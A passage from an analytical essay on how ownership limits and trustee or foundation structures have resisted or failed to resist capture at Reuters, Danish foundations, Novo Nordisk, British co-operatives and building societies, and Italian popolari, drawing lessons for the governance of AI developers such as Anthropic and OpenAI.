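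Woodbridge's control fits the definition of capture, because the limit was meant to keep any one holder from controlling Reuters. The people responsible for enforcing the limit waived it openly and negotiated terms in return, so Woodbridge needed no nominee or secret agreement.

### What the trustees kept

The table compares the old rules with the terms of 2007.

| Situation | Before the takeover | Under the 2007 terms |
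|---|---|---|
| An outsider reaches 15% | Must sell the excess and cannot vote until then | Much the same effect |
| An outsider has or seeks 30% of the votes | Trustees can outvote all shareholders combined | Trustees and Woodbridge together can outvote the outsider |
| Woodbridge holds 53% | Forbidden | Allowed while the Thomson family controls Woodbridge |
| Woodbridge falls to 35% or less | Not applicable | Trustees can again outvote all shareholders combined |

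The combined business at first had a British and a Canadian parent company. To provide similar protection under Canadian law, the Canadian parent's terms multiplied everyone else's votes by one million once an outsider reached 15 per cent. An outsider with 20 of every 100 shares would have had 20 votes for every 80 million held by others, which is harsher than a voting cap.

The change to the 30 per cent rule made the trustees dependent on the family. Suppose that Woodbridge has 40 of 100 votes, a bidder has 35, other shareholders have 25, and the 15 per cent rule has failed to stop the bidder. Under the 2007 terms, the trustees receive 36 votes, just enough to exceed the bidder's. Together with Woodbridge, they have 76 of 136 votes, a majority. But if Woodbridge sides with the bidder, the trustees lose by 75 votes to at most 61. Before the takeover, the trustees could have cast more than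 100 votes and outvoted all the other shareholders combined.

In exchange, the trustees gained some control over how Woodbridge votes. Woodbridge must tell them in advance how it will vote on any shareholders' resolution. If they think its vote would conflict with the principles and the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to binding arbitration and the shareholders' meeting is delayed until there is a result. A speaker on a 2007 company call, published by Thomson Reuters, claimed that the new protections were "even more precise and even more sustainable" than the old ones. They were more precise, but they relied on a contract with a controlling shareholder, whereas the old rules had prevented anyone from becoming one.

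The trustees have since won another power, a veto over any sale of Reuters. In 2013 Ellemann-Jensen said he would recommend using the Founders Share to stop Thomson Reuters if it tried to sell its news business, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles chief we'd intervene in editorial sale* (2013). Graves questioned how the trustees could do so. In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold 55 per cent of its financial data business to investors led by the private equity firm Blackstone, and as part of that deal it agreed not to sell Reuters without the trustees' consent. Reuters also got a 30-year contract to supply the data business with news, which guaranteed it income.

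The same negotiations narrowed the first principle. After the takeover, the principle had said that Thomson Reuters must not pass into the hands of any one interest, although one family already owned more than half of the company. Thomson Reuters' *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2021) records that the 2018 agreement replaced "Thomson Reuters" in the principle with "Reuters", the name of the news business. This removed the most obvious contradiction, but the family still controls the company that owns Reuters.

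The family's stake has also grown. Woodbridge owned about 55 per cent in 2013. By April 2026 it held 67.9 per cent, and 70.6 per cent together with other family holdings, according to Thomson Investments Limited's *Schedule 13D* (2026). The 2007 terms set no maximum but barred Woodbridge from buying so many shares that the company would no longer trade publicly. The trustees cannot withdraw their approval of Woodbridge's stake while the family controls Woodbridge.

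The other shareholders now own less than 30 per cent between them, so an outsider who bought all their shares would still not trigger the 30 per cent rule. The trustees' best-known power therefore has little use unless the family sells. Their power over Woodbridge's votes and their veto on a sale of the news business matter more. Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) warns investors that Woodbridge can generally elect the whole board without anyone else's support.

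The trustees' independence partly depends on how they are chosen. There must be 14 to 18 of them, and a nomination committee proposes new ones, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*. The committee includes five existing trustees, two representatives of the company's board, representatives of press associations, and two people the chairman appoints after consulting the European Court of Human Rights. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors after consulting only the company. The Reuters method gives outsiders a formal role, and a buyer would find it harder to influence a majority of 14 trustees than of five. But the trustees who approved the Thomson takeover were also eminent, and there were 18 of them, including Gyllenhammar.

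### Why a trust might waive its own limit

A young journalist in Beijing asked Ellemann-Jensen how anyone could be sure that the trustees, having broken the first principle once, would not break it again. He called it a very good question and answered that one principle had conflicted with another, which may well happen again. He also conceded that his interviewer had "a point" in suggesting that the Thomson deal showed the trustees could not stop a transaction that both buyer and seller wanted.

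The trustees could legally have stopped the deal. The two episodes at Reuters suggest that trustees are most likely to enforce a limit against a buyer acting alone, and to relax it when the company needs money and its managers and shareholders favour a deal. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and one rests on a second-hand story. Still, AI developers need enormous amounts of capital, so their trustees may face the second situation more often than Reuters' did.

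Trustees can also use a trust's mission to justify waiving a limit. Reuters' trustees relied on the principle about resources to set aside the principle about ownership. Anthropic's trust has to promote the responsible development of advanced AI, and its trustees might argue for accepting a powerful investor because Anthropic can't influence the field without being one of its leaders. That argument could be sincere and even correct. It would be safer to require the agreement of a body with no interest in the deal before trustees can give up a limit, and to make any exemption expire. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could play a role similar to that body's at OpenAI.

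There are good reasons to allow waivers. An absolute limit might have left Reuters independent but too poor to report the news well. The trustees' mistake, if they made one, was to agree to a permanent exemption with no ceiling on the family's share of the votes.

### Companies owned by foundations

The Reuters trustees held a special share in a company that other people owned, whereas a Danish industrial foundation usually owns the controlling shares itself. A founder gives the shares to the foundation. It has no owners or members, and its board runs it according to a charter. The foundation can spend the dividends it receives on charity, research or support for the founder's family. Denmark has more than 1,300 foundations, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. About 400 of them own companies and matter economically, and together these account for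 a tenth of private business and half of Danish research.

Steen Thomsen, a professor at the school, has led much of the research on these companies. In *Industrial foundations as long‐term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) examined whether foundation ownership leads to long-term management. They used accounting data on almost all foundation-owned companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with Danish companies under other kinds of ownership. They found that foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership and less debt, changed managers less often and survived longer. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

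The findings fit the idea that foundations are patient owners, but some are ambiguous. Less debt makes bankruptcy less likely under any owner, which may partly explain why foundation-owned companies survive longer. A company may keep its managers because they are good or because nobody outside the foundation can replace them. Survival is also an odd measure of success for an AI developer, since a dangerous company might last a long time.

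The main difficulty is that founders choose which companies to give to foundations. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies are unusually sound and 60 per cent of them survive for several decades, while only 20 per cent of the other 800 do. Founders give 100 of the sound companies to foundations, and the change of owner has no effect on survival. Sixty of those 100 companies survive, as do 220 of the remaining 900, or about 24 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a large survival advantage for foundation-owned companies, even though foundation ownership did not cause it.

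Comparing companies of the same age, size and industry removes some of this bias, but not the part that comes from things only the founder knew, such as the quality of the managers or a promising product. Randomly assigning companies to foundation ownership would solve the problem, but it isn't practical.

Studies outside Denmark have the same difficulty. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a comparison of foundation-owned, family-owned and investor-owned companies in 28 countries. The foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings and remained financially competitive. This result is more relevant to AI because it concerns effects on people outside the company. But the higher scores may come from founders who cared about those effects and shaped their companies before creating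 the foundations.

The definition of foundation ownership also affects how far the results apply to AI developers. According to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, Thomsen presented a study of 237 companies in a talk, in which a foundation had to be the largest owner and hold at least 10 per cent of the votes. A foundation with 10 per cent may have influence without control, whereas the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. Foundations themselves also fund some of this research. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project it supports to build an international database of such companies and match them with comparable ones. This funding doesn't make the results wrong, but confirmation from researchers without it would be useful.

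### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

In October 2025 Novo Nordisk, the maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would leave after failing to agree with the Novo Nordisk Foundation on who should sit on the board. The directors had wanted to add some new members while keeping continuity, and the foundation wanted a much larger change. In November shareholders elected a new board chaired by Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who already chaired the foundation.

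The foundation owned about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's shares, but those shares carried about 77 per cent of the votes. Other investors owned most of the company, yet they could not have kept the directors in office even if they had all voted together. The structure that protects the company from outside buyers had also given the foundation the kind of control that a holding cap is meant to prevent.

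It is hard to judge so soon whether the foundation used its power well. The company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and the foundation thought the board had been too slow to respond, so it could claim to have acted as an attentive owner should. But its complaint was commercial, and all the directors who were independent of the foundation and the company's staff left as a result of the dispute. A foundation that depends on one company for most of its income has a strong interest in that company's profits, whatever its charitable purpose.

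The episode shows that a foundation can replace a board quickly, which is encouraging if you hope the OpenAI Foundation would do the same over safety. But Sørensen now leads both the foundation and the company it controls, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI, which is less encouraging.

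## Per-member limits in British co-operatives and building societies

British co-operatives and building societies rely on limits that apply to every member alike, rather than on trustees with the power to keep out a buyer, which Reuters had. Each member has one vote, however much money they have put in, and the law caps the shares that one member of a co-operative may hold. These limits make it hard for one person to take control, but ten building societies still became banks, or sold themselves to banks, between 1989 and 2000, because ordinary members stood to gain from voting for it.

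### One member, one vote

A co-operative is a business owned by its customers, producers or workers. Britain has more than 7,000 of them, with about 14 million members, according to the Law Commission's *Review of the Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014* (2024), a consultation paper from the body that recommends changes to English law. Every member is a shareholder. Many shares are withdrawable, meaning the co-operative pays the holder the share's value and cancels it, much as a bank pays out a deposit.

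If one member of a 1,000-member society supplies half of its capital, that member still has one vote in 1,000. Spreading the money among five nominees would add only five votes. The rule is vulnerable because co-operatives usually let anyone join. If only 100 members normally vote, a little over 100 obedient recruits, each with the smallest permitted share, could win an election.

The Law Commission has proposed making one vote per member part of the legal definition of a co-operative. Co-operatives UK, the sector's trade body, reports that the Commission's final recommendations and draft bill have slipped from 2026 to early 2027.

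### The ceiling on a member's shares

The earliest co-operative laws restricted the sale of shares. Under the Industrial and Provident Societies Act of 1852, members could withdraw their money but could not transfer their shares, so nobody could buy up the shares of other members. An Act of 1862 let each society decide whether to allow transfers. The rules of a society that allowed them had to provide for consent by its committee and confirmation by a general meeting.

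By the time of the *Industrial and Provident Societies Act, 1893*, the law also capped each member's interest in a society's shares at £200, unless the member was itself a registered society. The table shows how the cap rose and how many members holding the maximum a society would have needed to raise £1 million.

| Year of the law or order | Ceiling per member | Members needed to raise £1 million |
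|---|---|---|
| 1893 | £200 | 5,000 |
| 1965 | £1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1975 | £5,000 | 200 |
| 1981 | £10,000 | 100 |
| 1994 | £20,000 | 50 |
| 2014 | £100,000 | 10 |

The ceiling on each member's shareholding keeps a society from depending on one member's money. It isn't needed to stop large holders from outvoting the rest, because each member has only one vote. But a member who owned a third of a society's withdrawable shares could threaten to take the money out unless the board did as they asked. Many societies' rules let the board suspend withdrawals, which weakens the threat, but a society that used this power would struggle to sell more shares. With the ceiling, no member holds a large enough share of the total for the threat to matter, except in a very small society.

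The limits meant that societies had to raise their capital in small amounts, and inflation kept reducing the value of those amounts. Hansard (1919), the official record of Parliament, shows a member asking for an end to the £200 limit because money had lost so much of its value. The minister, Stanley Baldwin, replied that this would require legislation, which the government was not prepared to introduce. The *Industrial and Provident Societies Act 1975* raised the ceiling from £1,000 to £5,000, but by January 1980 it would have taken another £3,800 to restore its value, according to Hansard (1980). Inflation had therefore removed more than two-fifths of the ceiling's real value in under five years.

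Agricultural and retail societies pressed for an increase, and the government approved a ceiling of £10,000 (Hansard, 1981). *The Industrial and Provident Societies (Increase in Shareholding Limit) Order 1994* doubled it again, to £20,000. Two years later a member of Parliament suggested £50,000 to help societies raise capital, but the minister answered that there had been "little demand from the movement" for more (Hansard, 1996). The ceiling evidently constrained some societies at times and hardly affected others. Much of the difficulty came from fixing it in pounds, because inflation reduced its real value, which would not happen to a percentage limit such as the 15 per cent at Reuters.

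The present limit of £100,000 dates from 6 April 2014, according to *Mutuals Increase in Shareholding Limit* (2014), a note from the Financial Conduct Authority, which registers co-operatives. It covers only withdrawable shares, whereas the 1893 ceiling covered all shares. A wealthy backer can therefore put in more than £100,000 by buying non-withdrawable shares. This exception is sensible because the backer still has only one vote and can't threaten to take the money back.

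The Law Commission also proposes limiting the interest that societies pay on shares to rates that are reasonable and necessary to attract the money. The rest of a co-operative's surplus would go to members according to how much they buy from it, sell to it or work for it. An investor would then have only one vote and no prospect of large profits. These terms suit a village shop or a farmers' dairy, but an AI developer could hardly raise tens of billions on them. At the present per-member ceiling, £10 billion of withdrawable shares would require at least 100,000 members.

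### How building societies became convertible

A building society takes in savings and lends the money to people buying homes. Both savers and borrowers are members. The savers' accounts are legally shares, but a saver can withdraw only the money in the account and the interest on it. The society puts any earnings beyond its costs into better rates for members or into its reserves.

*Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) reports that by the mid-1990s the societies had built up £16 billion of reserves over 150 years. Before 1986 the members at any one time had almost no way to get at these reserves. Dissolving a society voluntarily required the signatures of three-quarters of its members, holding at least two-thirds of the shares. The alternative was a three-quarters vote at a special meeting and a court-supervised winding-up.

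The Building Societies Act 1986 created an easier route, called demutualisation, in which members could vote to transfer the business to a company and receive shares in it. Members received the shares free, and the shares had value from the first day because the company took over the society's reserves. Few people expected more than a handful of societies to convert.

Conversion to a new company required two votes. A simple majority of the borrowers who voted had to agree, whatever the turnout. Among savers, at least 20 per cent of those eligible had to vote, and three-quarters of those voting had to agree. In a society with 100,000 eligible savers, 15,000 votes in favour could be enough. Parliament changed the turnout rules in 1997. Cook and colleagues give the later requirement for savers as 50 per cent, which raises the minimum in the same example to 37,500 votes.

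Parliament had also tried to discourage people from joining just before a conversion. Under the Act, only those who had been members for two years could receive rights to shares "in priority to other subscribers". Abbey National, then the second-largest society, wanted to give free shares to newer members as well, and took the question to court. In January 1989 the judge decided that newer members could have priority over the general public, though not over others to whom the transfer document gave rights to shares. After the ruling, people who joined shortly before a conversion could collect a windfall.

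Abbey National converted the same year. Alliance & Leicester, Halifax, Woolwich and Northern Rock followed in 1997. Conversions from 1995 onwards, excluding Bradford & Bingley's at the end of 2000, took two-thirds of the sector's 1994 assets out of mutual ownership.

### Why nobody needed a large stake

Suppose a society has a million members and £1 billion of reserves, and a conversion would give each member free shares worth £1,000. A member with £100 in an account would receive the shares and keep the £100. Voting against means giving up £1,000 so that the reserves can benefit future savers and borrowers, who have no vote. If most members think only of their own money, the conversion passes without anyone buying votes or using nominees.

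One vote per member strengthens the incentive. When every member has the same vote and roughly the same windfall, those with the smallest savings in the society gain the most relative to what they deposited. If votes and windfalls were proportional to savings, a £100 account would bring little of either.

People soon noticed that, as the Independent later recalled, all they had to do was spend half a day on the high street opening an account at every building society they could see. The press called these savers carpetbaggers, and many made tens of thousands of pounds. They wanted to abolish the rules that kept the reserves out of reach, but they generally had no wish to run a society, so they do not fit the usual picture of capture.

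Until 1999, however, the boards of the converting societies supported conversion, and managers usually proposed it. A senior manager at Halifax predicted what would persuade members: "The single argument that will convince them is the release-of-value argument." Managers had financial reasons of their own. When Lloyds took over Cheltenham & Gloucester in 1995, the society's chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his salary. A campaign group reported that the pay of one Bradford & Bingley director rose from £87,698 in 1999 to £221,530 in 2000.

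Bradford & Bingley is the clearest case of carpetbaggers prevailing over a board. In April 1999, against the board's advice, 62 per cent of those voting backed conversion, although 60 per cent of the borrowers who voted wanted to remain mutual. The result did not meet the legal threshold, but the board responded by deciding to start the conversion process. Campaigners had won support with a projected average payout of £2,000. When the bank listed in December 2000, members received an average of 250 shares, worth £610 after a day's trading.

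### The 15 per cent limit after conversion

The *Building Societies Act 1986* gave converted societies some protection from buyers. A company that a society formed to take over its business could not issue shares, or register a transfer of them, if one person would then hold more than 15 per cent. This cap lasted until five years after the company took over the business. Any transfer that broke the rule was void, even if the company had registered it.

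The Act's text in force in June 1996 counted shares that nominees held for someone as that person's own, but it did not mention separate investors acting in concert. Parliament rewrote the section in March 1997 to count the parties to a concert agreement as one holder. Under its new test for a nominee, shares count as another person's if the holder can vote only on that person's instructions or with that person's consent. The company would still have to find out about such an arrangement to apply the test.

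Since 1997 the limit has ended early in three situations:

- The company takes over an authorised financial firm or substantially all of such a firm's business.
- Members holding at least 75 per cent of the voting shares pass a resolution to end it.
- The regulator lifts it in the interests of depositors.

Before the rewrite, only the Bank of England could lift the limit, and only to protect depositors. The shareholders' exception is difficult to use because the 75 per cent is a share of all the voting stock, so a holder who doesn't vote in effect votes to keep the limit. Thousands of former savers hold a few hundred shares each and are likely not to vote. The takeover exception is easier to use, because a board that wants to remove the limit can buy another financial firm.

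A bank could also avoid the limit by buying a society directly, as Lloyds did, because the limit applied only to a company that the society had specially formed. Parliament instead made such takeovers harder to approve. A takeover requires a higher turnout of savers than a conversion does, according to guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2015).

Five years' protection from bidders also appealed to managers. Cook and colleagues suggest that medium-sized societies such as Northern Rock and Alliance & Leicester may have converted partly to avoid a contested takeover. The rule against outside control may therefore have given managers another reason to abandon mutual ownership.

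### What became of the converted societies

None of the ten societies is still independent. Four sold themselves to banks: Cheltenham & Gloucester to Lloyds, National & Provincial to Abbey National, Bristol & West to the Bank of Ireland, and Birmingham Midshires to Halifax. The other six listed on the stock market, and an Independent article reposted by Lib Dem Voice in 2008 said that none of these was left. The journalist Paul Gosling reports that Abbey National became part of Santander, that Barclays bought Woolwich, and that Halifax, Northern Rock, Alliance & Leicester and Bradford & Bingley had to be rescued.

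Many societies that stayed mutual also lost their independence. Cook and colleagues cite research showing that 115 of 200 societies disappeared through mergers with other societies between April 1981 and April 1993. Their members joined another mutual and outside shareholders gained no access to the reserves, whereas the buyers of the converted societies were banks with outside shareholders.

The rescues matter more than the changes of ownership. Shareholders can gain a lot when a bank's risks pay off and can lose only what they invested, so they may want it to take more risk than savers would. Several studies that Cook and colleagues reviewed in 2001, before any of the failures, found that mutual financial firms took fewer risks than investor-owned ones. Gosling blames serious errors at Northern Rock and Halifax for part of the later banking collapse. Many banks that had never been mutual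 also failed, so conversion was not the only cause. But taxpayers helped pay for the rescues and had no vote on the conversions.

### Whether conversion served the members

Supporters of conversion argued that members owned the societies and were entitled to decide. In July 1999 Parliament's Treasury Committee proposed giving borrowers equal weight with savers, raising turnout requirements for carpetbaggers' resolutions and limiting windfalls to people who had been members for two years, according to The Independent's *MPs urge change in conversion law* (1999). The government was wary of such protections. Patricia Hewitt, a Treasury minister, said in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, *Building societies*) that many of the societies' proposals would make boards less accountable or limit the rights of members, "especially the less well off". Her concern was reasonable, since a high minimum deposit,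 for example, keeps out poor savers as well as speculators.

Supporters also said that societies needed shareholders' capital to grow. A parliamentary group concluded in 2004 that the drive for new capital was the main cause of demutualisation, according to Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK*. But Cook and colleagues report that analysts found in 1999 that the converting societies had stronger capital than those that stayed mutual, and that all the converting societies aimed to reduce their capital ratios afterwards. Societies that stayed mutual could also borrow against their reserves. The head of the Building Societies Association told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that the sector's assets had roughly doubled over the previous decade (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

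Northern Rock told a parliamentary inquiry in 2006 that it had performed strongly since converting in 1997, and its spokesperson said that "mutual status does not encourage efficiency", according to MPA, a mortgage industry magazine. Its later rescue makes it a poor example of the benefits of conversion, though one bank's failure does not refute the general claim that conversion improves efficiency. American research on insurers found that investor-owned companies controlled costs better than mutuals within their own lines of business.

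Conversion often left borrowers worse off despite the windfall. In 1999 the average gap between what building societies charged on loans and paid on savings was 1.55 percentage points, about half a point less than at the large commercial lenders. If borrowers and savers each bore half of that difference, someone with a £50,000 mortgage would pay £125 more a year after a conversion and use up a £610 windfall in about five years. The Treasury Committee estimated that a typical mortgage payer was worse off after four years. A carpetbagger with £100 in savings would lose only about 25p a year in interest.

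The Building Societies Association and one of its member societies partly funded Cook and colleagues' research, so the findings warrant some caution. Still, their figures explain why savers and borrowers at Bradford & Bingley voted differently. Conversion was very good for people with small savings and no mortgage, at least until they needed to borrow.

### Signing windfalls away to charity

The most common defence against carpetbaggers was charitable assignment. New members had to agree when opening an account that any windfall from a future conversion would go to charity. Nationwide, the largest remaining society, introduced this requirement in November 1997. Members who had signed could still vote for conversion but would not receive the windfall.

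Like OpenAI's return cap, assignment weakens the financial motive without changing voting rights. It is stricter in that it takes the whole windfall, whereas OpenAI's investors could keep returns up to the cap. The charity that would receive the windfall has no vote on the conversion.

Assignment does not bind people who were already members. Suppose a tenth of a society's savers leave each year and new ones replace them. After three years, about 27 per cent of savers will have signed an assignment. If they vote at the same rate as everyone else and all oppose conversion, they can block the three-quarters majority that conversion needs. In the first year or two, the older members could still outvote them. Assignment is also no obstacle to someone who wants the business itself, such as the bidder who sought control of the Chelsea Building Society in April 2000.

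Assignment does not seem to have put off ordinary savers. Nationwide attracted more than two million new customers between November 1997 and April 2001. Its members rejected a proposal to convert, as did members of Britannia, another large society. The wave of large conversions ended in 2000, according to a Cass Business School report for the Building Societies Association.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to assignment. Societies were also suspending the memberships of suspected carpetbaggers and ruling their proposals invalid, and the turnout rules had become stricter. Conversion was also less tempting because bank shares had fallen and Bradford & Bingley's members had received less than a third of what campaigners had projected. Cook and colleagues thought that assignment "may, to some extent, have succeeded" but that societies would need new legislation to be secure. In 2001,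 more than three years after new members had begun signing away their windfalls, Nationwide's board was still refusing carpetbaggers another vote.

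## One vote per member in the Italian co-operative banks

At Banca Popolare di Milano (BPM), an Italian co-operative bank that gave each member one vote, employees organised to choose who ran the bank. Their association held the balance of power for about a decade, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Bpm*, although employees owned only a few per cent of the shares. Carpetbaggers at British building societies, which also gave each member one vote, wanted a payout, and few cared who ran the society afterwards.

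### Four barriers to control

BPM was one of the *banche popolari*, or people's banks, which began as co-operatives in the nineteenth century. Some grew into large groups with shares on the stock exchange. A deputy director general of the Bank of Italy, which supervises banks, described them to the Senate in 2011. There were then 37, and they accounted for about a fifth of the banking system's assets, according to Tarantola (2011), in *La riforma delle banche popolari*. Four rules made them hard to take over:

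- Each member had one vote.
- No member could own more than 0.5 per cent of the shares. Anyone over the limit had a year to sell the excess before losing the income from it. Investment funds were exempt.
- A member could cast only a few other members' votes by proxy. The average limit rose from 3.1 proxies in 2008 to 4.3 in 2011.
- The board could refuse to admit a buyer of shares as a member.

The rules also discouraged investment. As Tarantola pointed out, an institution has little reason to invest more if a larger stake gives it no more say in how the bank uses the money. Several bills before the Senate would have raised the 0.5 per cent ceiling, and she suggested letting each bank choose its own, up to 3 per cent.

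### The 2011 election at Banca Popolare di Milano

In October 2011 BPM's members elected a supervisory board, which would appoint the bank's management board. More than 4,000 members attended and cast about 8,000 votes, including proxies. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, reported the result.

| List | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amici della Bipiemme ("Friends of BPM"), the employees' association | 4,246 | 52.6% |
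| Marcello Messori, backed by the bank unions Fabi and Fiba | 2,274 | 28.2% |
| Piero Lonardi, for members who were not employees | 1,375 | 17.0% |
| Investindustrial, the fund of the investor Andrea Bonomi | 143 | 1.8% |
| Assogestioni, the fund managers' association | 27 | 0.3% |

The Amici won an absolute majority. Their main rivals also had bank unions' support, so four-fifths of the votes went to lists that employees' organisations had put forward or backed. Employees owned about 3 to 4 per cent of BPM's capital in 2015, according to Uilca's *La governance scalda i soci Bpm* (2015), a press article republished by another bank union. If their stake was similar in 2011, the Amici's share of the vote was at least thirteen times the employees' share of the capital. Some of the Amici's votes probably came from employees' relatives and other members.

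The large investors had almost no votes. Blitz Quotidiano reported that, as the meeting opened, the chairman named five institutions with a combined 16.35 per cent of the shares, including the French bank Crédit Mutuel with 4.99 per cent and Bonomi's fund with 2.67 per cent. Each had one vote, apart from any proxies, and each held more than the 0.5 per cent ceiling. The exemption for funds does not explain how banks came to hold so much, so either they had another exemption or BPM had not made them sell.

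Bonomi became chairman anyway because the Amici supported him. An investor who wanted to run BPM needed the association's support far more than shares.

### Why equal votes favour whoever can organise

Suppose a bank has 60,000 members and a tenth of them vote, in person or by proxy. An association that can deliver 3,001 votes wins the election with the support of about 5 per cent of the membership. If each person at the meeting may carry three proxies, the association needs 751 people to attend.

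Tarantola reported that average attendance at members' meetings was 9.6 per cent. Most members had good reason to stay at home, since a meeting could take up most of a day and one vote in thousands was very unlikely to change the result. Employees had much more to gain from attending because the board's decisions affected their jobs. They also saw each other every day at work, and their unions could tell them when to turn up and how to vote.

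In an ordinary company, an investor with hundreds of millions at stake might take the trouble to oppose groups that get their power from numbers. Under one vote per member, that investor has the same single vote as a small shareholder. The cap therefore weakens the people with the most money to lose from bad management, and these groups face less opposition.

The employees did not need nominees, because each was a real member who owned their own shares. Rules against acting in concert are also of little use. Votes did not depend on shares, so adding the association's shares together would change nothing. Treating its members as a single holder would leave thousands of people with one vote between them, which is hard to justify when they have only agreed with their colleagues. Anthropic's staff, whose Class E shares vote only on limited matters, would be similarly easy to organise.

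### The regulators' campaign against the association

The Bank of Italy inspected BPM from September 2010 to March 2011. Its inspectors wrote that BPM's governance prevented a recovery and limited managers' autonomy, according to MF, a financial newspaper. The Bank of Italy then made BPM hold extra capital, a requirement it lifted only in June 2014, as FIRSTonline (2014) reported.

The central bank also wanted members to raise BPM's limit on proxies from three to five, so that more absent members would have a say. Members voted on this in 2011, before the October election. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the association's president, Alessandro Dall'Asta, said he feared that organised groups that put capital before people would use the extra proxies to win. BPM's chairman, Massimo Ponzellini, supported the change and told members that nobody could conquer the bank while it remained a co-operative.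 The proposal failed, with 2,093 votes against it, which Blitz Quotidiano put at 54 per cent of those present.

Dall'Asta led the best-organised group in the room, but he was right that extra proxies help anyone who can collect them. Still, extra proxies might not have changed much. The October figures imply that people at that meeting held about one proxy each on average, so the limit of three was not the reason most absent members didn't vote.

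The Bank of Italy could have taken the harsher step of suspending the votes of the association's members, but Blitz Quotidiano noted that employees' relatives were also members of the bank and could still have voted. The association eventually gave way to pressure from the Bank of Italy and Consob, the market regulator, while Bonomi, whom it had helped into office, turned against it. According to Paronetto's *Bpm, referendum sugli Amici*, BPM stopped letting the association meet on the bank's premises, so its delegates hired a parish hall and voted unanimously to dissolve it, subject to a referendum of the members.

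The association's members kept their votes after it was dissolved. Paronetto argued in *Bpm poco contendibile anche senza Amici* that anyone who wanted to control BPM would still need the employees' support. A later contest to chair the supervisory board supports this. According to press coverage collected by the union Uilca, its candidate won with 954 votes, while Lonardi received 903 and Bonomi's preferred candidate 516. A plan to turn BPM into an ordinary company had already stalled.

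The campaign had some effect. After another inspection in 2013, the Bank of Italy found that employees' organisations were interfering less, according to Uilca. But it found that tensions between BPM's governing bodies were delaying the business plan, and it pressed the bank to convert.

### Loans to buy shares at Banca Popolare di Vicenza

Managers at Banca Popolare di Vicenza, an unlisted co-operative bank in north-eastern Italy, used side arrangements to find buyers for its shares. European Central Bank inspectors found that the bank had lent customers €974.9 million to buy its shares, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Its membership rose by 57 per cent to 108,000 over two years (Blitz Quotidiano).

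Capital is supposed to absorb a bank's losses, but shares bought with the bank's own money cannot do that reliably. A customer might borrow €62,500 from the bank to buy 1,000 of its shares at €62.50, the price Vicenza's board set with help from consultants it paid. The bank would then appear to have €62,500 of new capital. The shares later fell to €0.10, which would leave the customer with €100 of stock and a debt of €62,500. Unless the customer could repay from other money, the bank would lose most of the loan just when it needed the capital.

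Vicenza had to put €611.6 million into a reserve it could not use and set aside another €339.7 million for risks. It lost €1.05 billion in the first half of 2015 (FIRSTonline, 2015), though it attributed most of the loss to non-recurring items.

In March 2016 AGCM, the Italian competition authority, opened a case on the suspicion that Vicenza had tied mortgages and other loans to purchases of its shares or convertible bonds, sometimes by lending customers more than they had asked for. It found that the bank had made loans conditional on such purchases between 2013 and April 2015, and fined it €4.5 million, according to FIRSTonline's *Antitrust fines Popolare Vicenza for incorrect mortgages*. The fine was less than 0.5% of the €974.9 million.

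Supervisors were slow to find these loans because the paperwork rarely gave their purpose. Barbagallo (2017), testifying for the Bank of Italy, said inspectors first found the practice in 2013 at Veneto Banca, another popolare in the region, where a few loan approvals mentioned that the customer would buy the bank's shares. They had to reconstruct the other cases one at a time. Inspectors found the loans at Vicenza only in 2015, after the central bank noticed something odd in the fund Vicenza used to buy back its own shares.

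Vicenza's managers seem to have wanted the capital more than the votes. But every borrower who became a member could vote on the bank's board, and owing the bank money gave them a reason not to cause trouble. Because the bank itself made the loans, managers could use the members' own money to create friendly voters.

On 23 June 2017 the ECB concluded that Banca Popolare di Vicenza was failing or likely to fail (ECB, *'Failing or Likely to Fail' Assessment of Banca Popolare di Vicenza*, 2017). Two days later the government issued a decree dealing with both Vicenza and Veneto Banca, which Pezzuto (2017) discusses in *La liquidazione delle banche venete*. Vicenza had by then become an ordinary company, but the change came too late to save it.

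### The forced conversions of 2015

In January 2015 the Italian government issued an emergency decree, which parliament confirmed in March, that barred any popolare from having more than €8 billion of assets. A bank above the threshold had to become an ordinary company, shrink or go into liquidation. Existing banks had 18 months to comply from the date of the Bank of Italy's detailed rules. According to evidence from Consob's chairman, published by the lower house of parliament (Camera dei deputati, 2015), the decree affected the ten largest popolari, including BPM, Vicenza and Veneto Banca.

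In *Audizione nell'ambito dell'istruttoria legislativa sul disegno di legge C. 2844*, Rossi (2015), the Bank of Italy's director general, said the bill's main purpose was to let these banks raise capital quickly. Their average core capital ratio was only slightly below that of other large Italian banks, but most had passed the ECB's 2014 review only because they had raised capital in a hurry. Bad loans made up 18.7 per cent of their lending, two percentage points more than in the banking system as a whole.

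Rossi also blamed the voting rules. Little more than one member in ten took part in meetings, and directors had to run something like an election campaign to mobilise several thousand people, which tempted them to hand out favours. He conceded that banks of every legal form had got into trouble under a dominant person or clique, but thought the co-operative form made this more likely at a large bank. AGCM (2015) added that many popolari sat at the top of groups of ordinary companies, so the parent's voting rules could shield the whole group from a takeover.

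The banks' supporters asked for some protection after conversion. Rossi opposed a cap on holdings, which he considered one of the main weaknesses of the old system. He could accept a cap on votes if it left takeovers possible and was lifted when a bank urgently needed capital. Parliament allowed the converted banks a temporary voting cap of 5 per cent.

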